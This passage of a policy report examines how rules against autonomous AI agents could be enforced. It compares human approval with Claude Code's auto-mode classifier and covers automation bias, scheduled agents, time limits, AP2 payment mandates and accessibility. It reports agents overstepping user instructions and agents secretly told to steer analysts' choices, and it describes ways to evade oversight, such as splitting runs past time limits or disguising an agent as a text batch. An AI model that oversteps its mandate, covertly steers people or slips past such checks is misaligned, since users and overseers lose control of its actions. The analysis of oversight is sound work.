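Anthropic was defending a change to its own product and had built the classifier itself. The testers were in an unfamiliar environment where they had nothing to lose, and a programmer whose own files were at risk might have read more carefully. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. The 89% is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Even so, the testers would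 have had to do more than six times as well to match the classifier.

People sometimes review better than this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach.

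Differences between the two experiments probably explain much of the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers met one bad command among dozens of routine ones. Some of Yan's participants may also have read the prompt and approved it because they wanted the lounge pass, not because they weren't paying attention. An invoice clerk is closer to Anthropic's testers, because forged invoices are rare and look much like real ones.

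### Prompts and plans in ordinary use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). The approval rate alone is weak evidence that users approve without review, because most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they are evidently willing to say no.

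Many users have turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule allowing certain commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover programs such as Python, which can do almost anything, so a rule that seems narrow can in effect allow everything. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

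Impatience only partly explains why users approve actions without review. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners from October 2026, attributes some repeated approvals to fatigue and pressure to deliver, and warns against treating them as evidence of what users want. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes more generally that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it.

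The invoice clerk has the same difficulty. A prompt may accurately show a supplier's name, an account number and $4,200, but even an attentive clerk cannot recognise a forgery without also seeing the purchase order and the account that the company paid last time.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode checks actions in several steps, which Anthropic described in March. Actions that only read files go ahead immediately, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can reverse. Most other actions, including terminal commands and web requests, go to the classifier. Auto mode ignores rules as broad as "allow anything in Python" because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier.

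The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, or the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain hidden instructions from an attacker. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking. If it decides to block an action, it considers the action again, reasoning step by step.

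In Anthropic's tests in March, the quick judgement blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions by the company's own staff, and the second look cut this to 0.4%. But the second look also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up" a piece of work, for instance, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite its history.

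When an agent's action is blocked, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If a script started the session and there is nobody to ask, Claude Code stops.

The classifier has other blind spots. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode's design with a different model as the classifier and found that it often missed harm hidden in the programs a command runs. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

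The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more of the work where mistakes are serious.

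Auto mode spread quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview on March 24 and general availability on July 10. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On October 22, Anthropic said most Claude apps on those plans would follow within a week. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it is now the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions of Claude Code, though users can switch back. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

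### Fewer human decisions, more blocked commands

The approval test classifies manual mode as human-in-the-loop and auto mode as autonomous, so a server that enforced the test would accept manual approval and refuse auto mode. For every 1,000 dangerous commands like those in Anthropic's experiment, manual approval would let about 864 through, compared with about 110 in auto mode. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would let about 104 through, but the classifier would provide nearly all of the protection.

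Under the effective-review test, however, manual mode would also count as autonomous if reviewers had to catch more than half of bad actions, because the people in Anthropic's experiment caught far fewer. Yan's participants caught 59.6% and would pass. Both groups had buttons to allow or refuse an action, so a provider can't determine the catch rate from the design of the harness. The rate depends on how rare the bad actions are, how clearly the prompt describes them, and who is reviewing.

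Auto mode does not necessarily keep a human in control. The classifier is also an Anthropic model, so a flaw in how the company trains its models could affect both the agent and its reviewer. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch honest mistakes and excessive initiative, not an agent with goals of its own. It also differs from the guard Bengio proposes, which would have no goals of its own. People who want to limit autonomy because they distrust the models will not be reassured by having one model approve another's actions.

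People may also supervise in ways that an approval log doesn't record. The Decoder reports earlier Anthropic data showing that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at around 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That would count as human control under the interruption test if they notice the problem in time.

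The choice of test therefore depends on the rule's purpose. For preventing damage such as deleted databases, the evidence favours a good classifier over a tired reviewer. But if the rule is meant to keep decisions with people, a classifier can't satisfy it however many commands it blocks, and neither can a reviewer who approves commands without reviewing them.

### Automation bias and blame

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to defer to a machine. People follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. According to a Drexel University professor quoted by Inc. Russia, employees form this habit when an AI system is reliable for months and they learn that checking it rarely changes the result, yet their employer still expects them to catch an error when one occurs.

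Expertise does not reliably protect people from an agent's influence. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to assess a fictional advice programme for farms. They made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers had secretly told each agent to favour one option, picked at random, and to argue for it without distorting the data. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected without any influence. When the agent disagreed with a preference an analyst had already stated, the analyst switched in 60% of cases.

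Since both options were reasonable, the analysts weren't wrong to agree with the agent. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* adds that the experiment covered a single task and used agents set up to take a side. But 52% of those who answered a final questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Similarly, Yan found that participants who set rules for the agent in advance blocked less overreach than those who approved each action, yet felt just as much in control. A provider therefore can't establish that users are in control by asking them.

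Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. In Green's view, such policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms do. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed oversight works before the public reviewed and approved the plan. Applied to the invoice agent, this standard would require the company to show that its clerks catch bad payments, not just that they have an "approve" button.

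Responsibility can also fall on the reviewer. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, and the system's reputation survives. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the available readings suggested that there was too much, so the operators shut off the backup pumps. Early news coverage blamed human error and gave much less attention to the control room's design or to managers who had put off repairs.

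Elish's cases are individual accidents, so they don't establish how common this is, but they closely resemble the clerk's situation. After a forged invoice goes through, the log shows the clerk's name and the approval time, but not that the clerk had 39 other payments to approve that afternoon or that the prompt left out the supplier's usual account number. A refusal rule that requires only a click could provide someone to blame without making the payment any safer. It is fairer to hold the Gusto engineer responsible than the clerk, because the engineer chooses when to review by hand and has the time and knowledge to do it.

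### Limits on the approval rate

One remedy is to ask people less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that each prompt reduces. In this model, a reviewer may catch a malicious action among five requests but approve the same action if it is the three-hundredth. These results come from modelling, not experiments on people, but Anthropic's testers did get worse at reviewing as the number of prompts grew.

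A server that receives a signature for each payment could easily limit approvals, for example by accepting no more than 20 an hour from one clerk and holding the rest. But Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so a limit that only prevented fatigue would still leave most of them approved. In another part of Yan's study, a model handled routine actions and sent participants 10 prompts instead of 18, and those 10 included all seven cases of overreach. Participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the people who saw every prompt.

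A limit also makes it more important to choose correctly which actions need approval. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft favours sending people only the high-impact or uncertain actions. That makes good use of their time, but if a classifier chooses the actions, reviewers can't catch the ones it wrongly passes.

### Approving plans instead of steps

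The 39% rejection rate suggests that people think harder about plans than about single commands. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they noticed a danger. The analysts' experiment is another reason for caution, because a capable agent can argue persuasively for the plan it prefers.

A server could enforce approval of a plan only if the plan is specific enough to compare with the agent's actions. Suppose that the agent reads the month's invoices and lists 40 payments, each with a payee, an account number and an amount. The clerk signs the list once, and the server releases only the payments that match it exactly. The clerk can also look at the whole list together, where a duplicate or an unfamiliar supplier may stand out. A plan to "pay all valid invoices" gives the server nothing to compare the payments with, because the agent will decide later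 which invoices are valid.

Carelessness does more harm when a person approves invoices as a list, though, because one signature can let through every forged invoice on the list, rather than just one as with separate approvals.

### Reviewing a sample

According to Inc. Russia, even a non-technical employee at Anthropic would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce. Carefully reviewing a random sample might be better than glancing at everything.

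Carefully reviewing a sample of payments can stop fewer forgeries than briefly checking all of them. If a clerk carefully reviews 10% of payments before they go out and catches 90% of the forgeries among them, the company stops 9% of all forgeries. A clerk who checked every payment briefly and caught forgeries at the testers' rate of 13.6% would stop more. The careful clerk would have to review about 15% of payments to match that.

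Sampling works better for discovering that something is wrong. If 20 forged invoices arrive in a month, a 10% sample has an 88% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9^20), and a careful reviewer who finds it can halt the agent and check the rest. With a single forgery, the chance is only 10%. A server could choose the sample, so that the company couldn't steer it towards easy cases, and hold those payments until somebody signed for them, but it couldn't detect whether that person had been careful.

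### Planted test prompts

Planted bad payments, like the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment, would provide some evidence of that. Suppose clerks must catch at least five out of ten. If each planted payment is an independent test, a clerk who catches 90% almost always passes, while one who catches 13.6% passes less than 1% of the time.

The provider could run such tests itself if it displays each payment on its own page and holds the tool call until the clerk signs. It would add a payment that no agent had proposed and never release it. This would be dangerous in a customer's own harness, which might carry out the planted payment. With such customers, the provider would have to rely on the results they reported, and a customer that wanted to keep its agent running would have a reason to make the tests easy.

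The tests also take time. If one payment in every 100 is planted, a clerk who handles 40 payments an afternoon will need 25 afternoons to see ten planted ones. Planting them more often gives results sooner, but it may also keep the clerk more alert than real forgeries would. This version of the effective-review test is the easiest to enforce, because a server could suspend a clerk's authority to approve payments after a failed test. However, a clerk who passed earlier tests may not have read today's invoice.

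## Scheduled jobs and long delegated tasks

A clerk who approves a payment decides seconds before the money moves. When an AI makes payments in a nightly run or works through a backlog of them, the manager who authorized the work did so much earlier, without knowing which payments would follow. A rule against autonomous operation must therefore specify how far in advance a person can authorize an action and still count as being in the loop.

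### Three kinds of nightly job

Companies ran jobs overnight long before language models, and many jobs that use a model leave it very little freedom. Suppose a company sets a timer for 2 a.m. The timer could start any of these:

- **A text batch.** The model summarises the day's invoices, and the summaries sit in a folder until somebody reads them.
- **A fixed script.** Ordinary code opens each invoice and asks the model for the amount due. The code compares that amount with the purchase order and pays if they match.
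- **A recurring agent.** The model gets the inbox, the purchase records and the payment tool, and chooses what to do with them.

A rule based on who starts the run can't separate these jobs, because the timer starts all of them. It would class the text batch as autonomous, although the batch only produces summaries and can't make payments. It would also make the opposite mistake with Claude Code's scheduled tasks, which have a "Run now" button. If somebody clicked the button and then went home, the same agent with the same instructions would count as human-in-the-loop.

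A better question is who chooses the next action. In the fixed script, a programmer chose the whole sequence and the model only fills in a number. The script can still pay a forged invoice, but it can't add a step, such as emailing the supplier or looking for another account to pay from. Google Play makes an exception for fixed scripts in its rules on accessibility tools.

This difference is partly visible in the requests a server receives. An agent's requests usually include a list of tools, and later requests contain the results of its tool calls. The text batch and the fixed script look alike to the server, since in both cases it receives an invoice and returns text. A developer could also disguise an agent as a text batch by asking the model to describe its next action in plain words and having the harness carry out that action.

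### Recurring agents on sale

According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, paying subscribers can run a task as often as once an hour. Some plans also allow events, such as an arriving email, to start a task up to 30 times an hour. Claude Code's scheduled tasks run on Anthropic's computers while the user's laptop is closed. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* gives the example of an agent that takes the top bug from a list at 2 a.m. every night, attempts a fix and opens a draft for people to review.

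Tasks that respond to events complicate the start test further. If a supplier's email sets off the invoice agent, a person started the run, but that person might be the forger. The test would have to specify who must start the run. Some recurring tasks begin without any request from the user. For example, OpenAI may add a weekly finance update when somebody connects a bank account to ChatGPT.

The products also differ in what an agent may do while nobody is there. Anthropic tells Claude to treat the saved prompt as its assignment, but not as consent to particular actions. The prompt is "not live user input", because when the timer fires, Claude can tell only that an authorised session stored the prompt earlier. New runs normally start in auto mode, where a classifier decides on most actions but some wait until a person answers. In an earlier version of its guide, Anthropic described runs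 with no approval prompts.

ChatGPT likewise pauses a scheduled task when an action needs approval. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, instead runs scheduled tasks without asking for approval if the organisation's policy allows this, according to OpenAI's *Automations*. These runs rely on a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks attempts to go beyond the permitted files or network.

For invoices, a pause before payment is a reasonable compromise. The agent could match invoices with orders overnight and have 40 payments ready for a clerk to approve at nine. The company would keep most of the saving, and the rule would have to stop only the payments.

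A provider that operates the timer knows that a timer started the run. But customers can send requests using a timer on their own computers, so a rule that covered only the provider's scheduler would push people towards less visible ones. The timing of the requests may not reveal the timer either. In Claude Code's `/loop` feature, which repeats a prompt during a session, Claude can choose a delay of between a minute and an hour, so the gaps can be irregular, unlike those from the fixed timer behind the Moltbook study.

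### When a standing instruction goes stale

A standing instruction is stale if the person who gave it would not give it again, knowing what has changed since. For example, the company may have dropped a supplier, or a supplier may have changed its bank account. This definition is close to what matters, but a server can't apply it, so existing products use rougher signs of staleness.

The simplest limit on a scheduled task is its age. Claude Code's recurring `/loop` tasks expire after seven days, which Anthropic says limits how long a forgotten loop can run. Users who need longer can recreate the task or move it to the cloud scheduler. ChatGPT may pause inactive tasks, but its schedule settings include "Never end". If the user's connection to GitHub, which stores the code, lapses, Claude Code's cloud tasks skip their runs, and they turn off if the connection isn't restored within 72 hours.

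An age limit is clear and easy to enforce, but instructions become outdated at very different rates. A reminder of a parent's birthday stays valid for decades, while "pay whatever is due" can become dangerous overnight if a thief takes over a supplier's email account. If the manager has to renew the instruction every week, they may end up giving another approval without review. A lapsed GitHub connection is evidence of a problem with the account, not of whether the job still makes sense.

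A better instruction would state the circumstances it depends on. Suppose the manager authorises payments to 12 named suppliers at their existing bank accounts, up to $5,000 an invoice and $60,000 a month, for three months. The agent would have to return to the manager for a decision about any new supplier or changed account number. It could pay out at most $180,000 before somebody had to decide again. If the authorisation instead expired after seven days but had no spending limit, the agent could empty the account.

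OpenAI advises Codex users to test a prompt by hand before scheduling it and to review the first few results. These checks catch a badly written prompt but not one that later becomes outdated. The list of past runs may not show the problem either, because Anthropic explains that "Succeeded" in Claude Code means the session ended without a reported failure, not that the agent did what the prompt asked. A manager who only glances at the list could miss months of unfinished work.

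### How long agents work alone

The backlog differs because the manager's instruction is recent, but the agent then works for hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the most detailed early data on such runs. It timed Claude Code's turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

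The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that users' growing trust and more ambitious projects contributed, along with better models. The 99.9th percentile fell slightly after mid-January, when many new users joined.

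The same research found that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt Claude more. The extra interruptions may not all reflect closer monitoring, since users who approve each command by hand can reject a bad one at the prompt and have less need to interrupt. Most interruptions also don't seem to be about preventing harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

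*SWE-chat* (2026) collects real coding sessions by open-source developers. The developers interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but objected to its work after roughly 46% of prompts. Most of their supervision therefore came after the agent had stopped, which may be too late if the agent has already made a payment.

Agents now work alone for much longer. The February figures date from when Claude Code asked for approval by default, and the switch to auto mode has since greatly lengthened the time between interruptions. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and left three proposed changes to the code.

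*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured how long OpenAI employees' Codex agents ran in total. On June 11, 2026, the median employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total had reached about 71 hours a day, or an average of about three agents running around the clock. People outside OpenAI used Codex far less.

These figures leave out much of the unattended use. Johnston and colleagues excluded turns that ran as part of a batch script. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the analysis of 400,000 sessions that Osmani cites, covers only interactive sessions and notes that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity.

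### Time, steps and difficulty

A rule could limit how long an agent works, how many steps it takes or how difficult a task it attempts. A job can be high on one of these measures and low on another, though people often treat them as the same thing. The table gives invented figures for three jobs the invoice agent might do.

| Job | Working time | Tool calls | Time a clerk would need |
|---|---|---|---|
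| Pay 200 invoices by uploading one file to the bank | 3 minutes | 5 | 10 hours |
| Wait for the bank to confirm one payment | 45 minutes | 10 | 5 minutes |
| Search old emails for a missing order number | 15 minutes | 150 | 2 hours |

The file upload is by far the riskiest, but it takes the least time and the fewest tool calls.

An agent's working time depends heavily on its speed. Anthropic notes that a fast mode for one of its models generated output 2.5 times faster than normal. At that speed, a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating output would take 18 minutes, with no change in what the agent did or how closely anyone watched it. An agent can shorten the turn further by dividing work among several helpers at once.

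Counting steps avoids the problem of speed but requires a definition of a step. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents' demands on servers, found that the average request took about eight steps but 11 tool calls, because some steps contained several calls. The number also depends on the user. In Anthropic's data, a novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12. A low limit on steps would therefore most restrict the people best able to direct the agent.

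Task difficulty is usually measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The evaluator METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code was about 42 minutes. Anthropic points out that these figures don't conflict, since the first measures how long a person would need and the second how long the agent worked. Human times are hard to establish. METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

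Users are delegating harder work. In a small sample of individual Codex users, Johnston and colleagues found that the share who delegated at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A model estimated these times from the users' requests. A server could do the same, but its estimates wouldn't measure supervision, because a person can watch a hard task closely and ignore an easy one.

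Human involvement can also affect an agent's running time and its number of steps differently. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) looked at coding tasks in which a developer's comment sent the agent back to work. After the first comment, the agent's next run was 20.8 steps and 8.4 minutes shorter. After later comments, the number of steps fell slightly, but the duration did not change significantly.

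### Testing a time limit

Working time is the easiest of these measures for a server to enforce. A rule that stopped any agent after 45 minutes without human input would have stopped about one Claude Code turn in a thousand, based on the February figures. It would also have stopped the overnight run at Nuro, whose results people could review in the morning. But an agent can pay a forged invoice in well under a minute. To prevent that with a time limit alone, the server would have to stop agents after a few seconds, which would make them nearly useless.

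The limit would be more useful against harm that builds up slowly. An agent stuck in a loop might keep placing the same order, and the limit would cap the damage even if everybody had forgotten the agent was running. It would also partly address Bengio's concern, since a system pursuing a long-term goal would have to stop and wait for a person at regular intervals. Both benefits depend on the server recognising a long run as a single run.

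A developer can easily prevent that by splitting the task. After 44 minutes, the harness tells the agent to save its notes in a file, ends the run and starts a new one that reads the notes. The server receives a series of runs, each within the limit. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions, although it can do so in Claude Code. Even without splitting a task, an agent that a timer starts every hour and that runs for 44 minutes each time would work 17.6 hours a day. Ten agents working in parallel for 44 minutes would do more than seven hours of work.

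If the server instead added up the time for the whole account, a company with 50 careful clerks would reach the limit long before a single person with one unattended agent. A limit for each clerk would be fairer, but the provider would have to know which clerk was responsible for which run.

A limit on the number of steps has a similar weakness, because the agent can write a short program that makes 200 payments and run it with one tool call. A server might detect the program in the text of the call, but not if the agent had saved it to a file earlier.

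Some people would comply with the limit by checking in without looking. The manager in the meeting, for example, could press "yes" each time the phone shows "Continue?", every 45 minutes, without reviewing the work. The temptation grows with the number of agents. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Checking in on each agent every 45 minutes would mean 40,000 check-ins an hour. At ten seconds each, these would keep about 111 people busy continuously, and ten seconds isn't enough to review 45 minutes of work.

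A check-in is more useful if the person has something specific to decide. The server could show the manager the payments made since the last check-in, with new suppliers listed first, and hold further payments until the manager signs off. But the list and the hold would then provide most of the protection, and it would make more sense to trigger them after a set amount has been spent than after a set time.

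Anthropic argues that it is too early to require particular patterns of interaction, such as approval of every action, and that rules should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. Its later experiment on dangerous commands supports the point about approvals. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer runs, and its alternative is much harder to enforce, because a server can't measure whether someone is in a position to intervene the way it can measure whether 45 minutes have passed.

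### Signed limits for payments

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a published specification for purchases by AI agents. It draws a sharper line by asking who signed the purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assigns five roles, though one company can fill several of them:

| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, fills the cart and carries out the purchase |
| Trusted Surface | Shows the user what they are about to authorise and obtains their consent |
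| Credential provider | Supplies the means of payment, such as a card |
| Merchant | Sells the goods |
| Payment processor | Processes the payment for the merchant |

The user gives permission through digitally signed statements called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers paying for it.

With a human present, a purchase works as follows, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*:

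1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a record of the checkout.
2. The agent drafts the two mandates and sends them to the Trusted Surface.
3. The Trusted Surface shows them to the user, who consents with, for example, a fingerprint.
4. The Trusted Surface signs both mandates with the user's key. They include a hash of the merchant's record, a short code that changes if anybody alters the record.
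5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
6. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against the cart and starts the payment, and the processor checks that the payment belongs to that purchase.

If the user wants to leave, the agent asks for permission before it knows exactly what it will buy:

1. The agent drafts "open" mandates, which set constraints that an acceptable purchase must meet.
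2. The Trusted Surface shows the constraints to the user and signs the mandates with the user's key. The mandates also name the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent.
3. The user leaves.
4. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the record as before.
5. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact purchase with its own key.
6. The credential provider and the merchant check the agent's mandates against the ones the user signed, including every constraint that applies.

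If a constraint remains unresolved, the merchant or credential provider can return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact purchase.

The signature on the closed mandate therefore shows which mode applies. If the user signed it, a person approved this purchase, which satisfies the approval test. If the agent signed it, a person approved only the limits, which is closer to the plan test. Two auditors or a program would reach the same answer from the same records. AP2 requires ordinary, predictable code for these checks, even where an AI agent acts as the merchant or credential provider.

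The Trusted Surface must meet the stricter condition of being "non-agentic", which means that no language model handles its messages or does any of its processing. Otherwise, an agent that had misunderstood the user or been hijacked could show a price of $90 and obtain a signature for $900. This condition addresses the weakness of a security key with no screen.

AP2 leaves some gaps. It allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key instead of the user's, in which case the merchant has to trust that company's word that the user agreed. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task but doesn't require it, so a careless user could sign a mandate that lasts a year. The agent also drafts the constraints, and a user may accept them with a fingerprint without reading them.

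Suppose the manager signs a mandate to pay a named supplier up to $4,500 for one order before Friday. The agent can pay the supplier's $4,200 invoice on Thursday night while the manager sleeps. A forged invoice from a company the manager has never heard of fails the check against the mandate, even if the model classifies it as genuine. But if the manager signs a mandate for "any supplier, up to $5,000", the same forgery passes, since the signature proves that somebody set the limits but not that they are sensible.

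AP2 permits both modes. A law could require the user's own signature on, say, every purchase above $1,000. The merchant or credential provider, rather than the model or the serving stack, would then refuse purchases without it. This has a large advantage over methods that depend on the model's provider. A person who runs an open model at home can remove its safeguards, but still can't complete the purchase if the merchant requires a valid mandate.

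### Why open-ended work is harder to sign for

A payment has a payee, an amount and a time when the money leaves, and a program can compare each of these with a limit. Other parties also have to accept the payment before it goes through. AP2 requires anyone who adds a new kind of constraint to supply a data format and an exact procedure for evaluating it. "No more than $4,500" meets that requirement, but "a sensible fix for the top bug" does not.

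Open-ended work has no single point at which to check it. An agent that spends the night on a bug may read passwords, send data to an outside service and change 30 files, and any of those steps could cause damage. Usually no independent party, such as a merchant, has a reason to refuse a step. The harness checks the agent's actions, but it may belong to the person who wants the job done without interruption.

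A user can still set limits on where an agent works, such as which files it may change and which websites it may contact. Claude Code's scheduled tasks already have some of these limits. Anthropic explains that Claude by default puts its changes on separate branches, which are copies that don't affect the main version of the code, and that the owner can set rules on GitHub restricting which branches it may change. A person must still judge whether a fix is any good, but these limits let them do so the next morning, before the fix reaches customers. A morning review is too late to stop the agent from sending out a password overnight.

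## Accessibility tools

An accountant who pays invoices by voice decides on every payment, so a rule against autonomous operation should not stop the work. It might do so anyway, because the accountant's commands reach the computer through assistive software, whose signals can look as though no person were involved.

### How assistive software operates a device

A screen reader speaks the contents of the screen or sends them to a braille display, and its user moves from item to item with the keyboard. Switch input serves people who can press only one or two buttons. Software highlights the items on the screen in turn, and the person presses the switch when the right one is highlighted. With voice control, the user says what to press.

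On Android phones, these tools run as accessibility services. As Google's *Create an accessibility service* explains, Android notifies the service when something on the screen changes and lets it read the screen as a tree of labelled elements. If the accountant says "tap Send", the service finds the element labelled "Send" and clicks it by calling the function `performAction`. An agent could use the same function to click the button.

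Websites receive similarly artificial signals. A mouse click normally comes with events that track the pointer, but many screen readers send only the click, according to Adobe's *Interactions*, a guide for web developers. Tumath (2024) reported in *click events invoked with keyboard have fictitious screenX, screenY, clientX, clientY values* that keyboard clicks in WebKit, the engine behind Safari, carry the coordinates of the button's exact centre. Switch input can also look mechanical. If the highlight moves once a second, the gaps between presses tend to be whole numbers of seconds.

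A model provider's servers don't normally receive these signals, because the voice software turns speech into text first. The signals matter if the provider's own app reports the user's activity, or if the provider asks for proof that someone is there.

### Checks that disabled people may fail

A simple bot-detection plug-in shown at a 2021 Adobe event treated desktop visitors who never moved the mouse as probable bots. In *WebsiteBot Plug-in and Flagging Users with Accessibility Challenges*, catherine_kumseun (2021) asked whether the plug-in would misclassify people who navigate by keyboard.

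*A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) describes how 16 people, half of them blind or with low vision, did the same 60 computer tasks. Sighted participants averaged about 52 mouse actions per task, while screen-reader users averaged 179 key presses and no mouse actions. The researchers also gave the tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that normally works by pointing and clicking. It completed 78% of them that way, but only 42% when restricted to the keyboard. A detector that treats mouse activity as a sign of a human could therefore accept the agent and reject a blind person using a screen reader.

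An average error rate can hide this problem. If 1% of a provider's attended sessions come from people who never use a mouse, wrongly flagging all of those sessions adds at most one percentage point to a detector's overall false-alarm rate.

Inactivity timers, such as the one in Watch Mode, disadvantage people who are listening to a screen reader. Screen-reader users in the same study took 2.28 times as long per task as sighted users, partly because they often waited for the speech to finish. A 1,500-word contract takes five minutes to hear at 300 words a minute, and the listener might not press a key in that time.

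The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), cover time limits on websites. According to W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable (Level A)*, a site that sets a time limit must generally let users turn it off, lengthen it at least tenfold, or extend it when it is about to expire. If the site offers extensions, it must warn users and give them at least 20 seconds to respond with a simple action, such as pressing the space bar. NYU's *Definition for WCAG 2.0 success criterion 2.2.1* adds that the site must allow at least ten extensions, with an exception for real-time events such as auctions.

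A refusal rule could not easily let users turn the timer off, because companies with unattended agents would turn it off too. Letting users extend the time is more workable, but a script can also press the space bar. A device signature is harder to fake, and most people can touch a sensor or look at a camera. W3C's *Timing Adjustable* also recommends returning users to exactly where they were once they confirm they are present. An agent should therefore pause and keep its place when the timer runs out, instead of abandoning the task.

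Repeated confirmations also take some people longer. If the ratio of 2.28 held for approving payments, 40 approvals that took a sighted clerk ten minutes would take a screen-reader user about 23 minutes. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found that switching applications often made screen-reader users lose their place, so confirming in a separate app would add to this time.

Blind users may want an agent to check with them before it does something important. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) collected 1,258 commands that eight blind people gave a desktop agent over three weeks. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, fully completed 52.5% of them. Some participants avoided sensitive tasks such as banking, and one wanted the agent "to ask me before clicking something important". These responses favour asking for confirmation before consequential actions rather than at every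 step.

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots, are a particularly bad way to check whether a person is present. Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025) reports that screen-reader users ranked them the most problematic item in a survey by WebAIM, an accessibility organisation. Audio versions exclude many deaf people, and their deliberate distortion makes them hard for people with auditory processing disorders.

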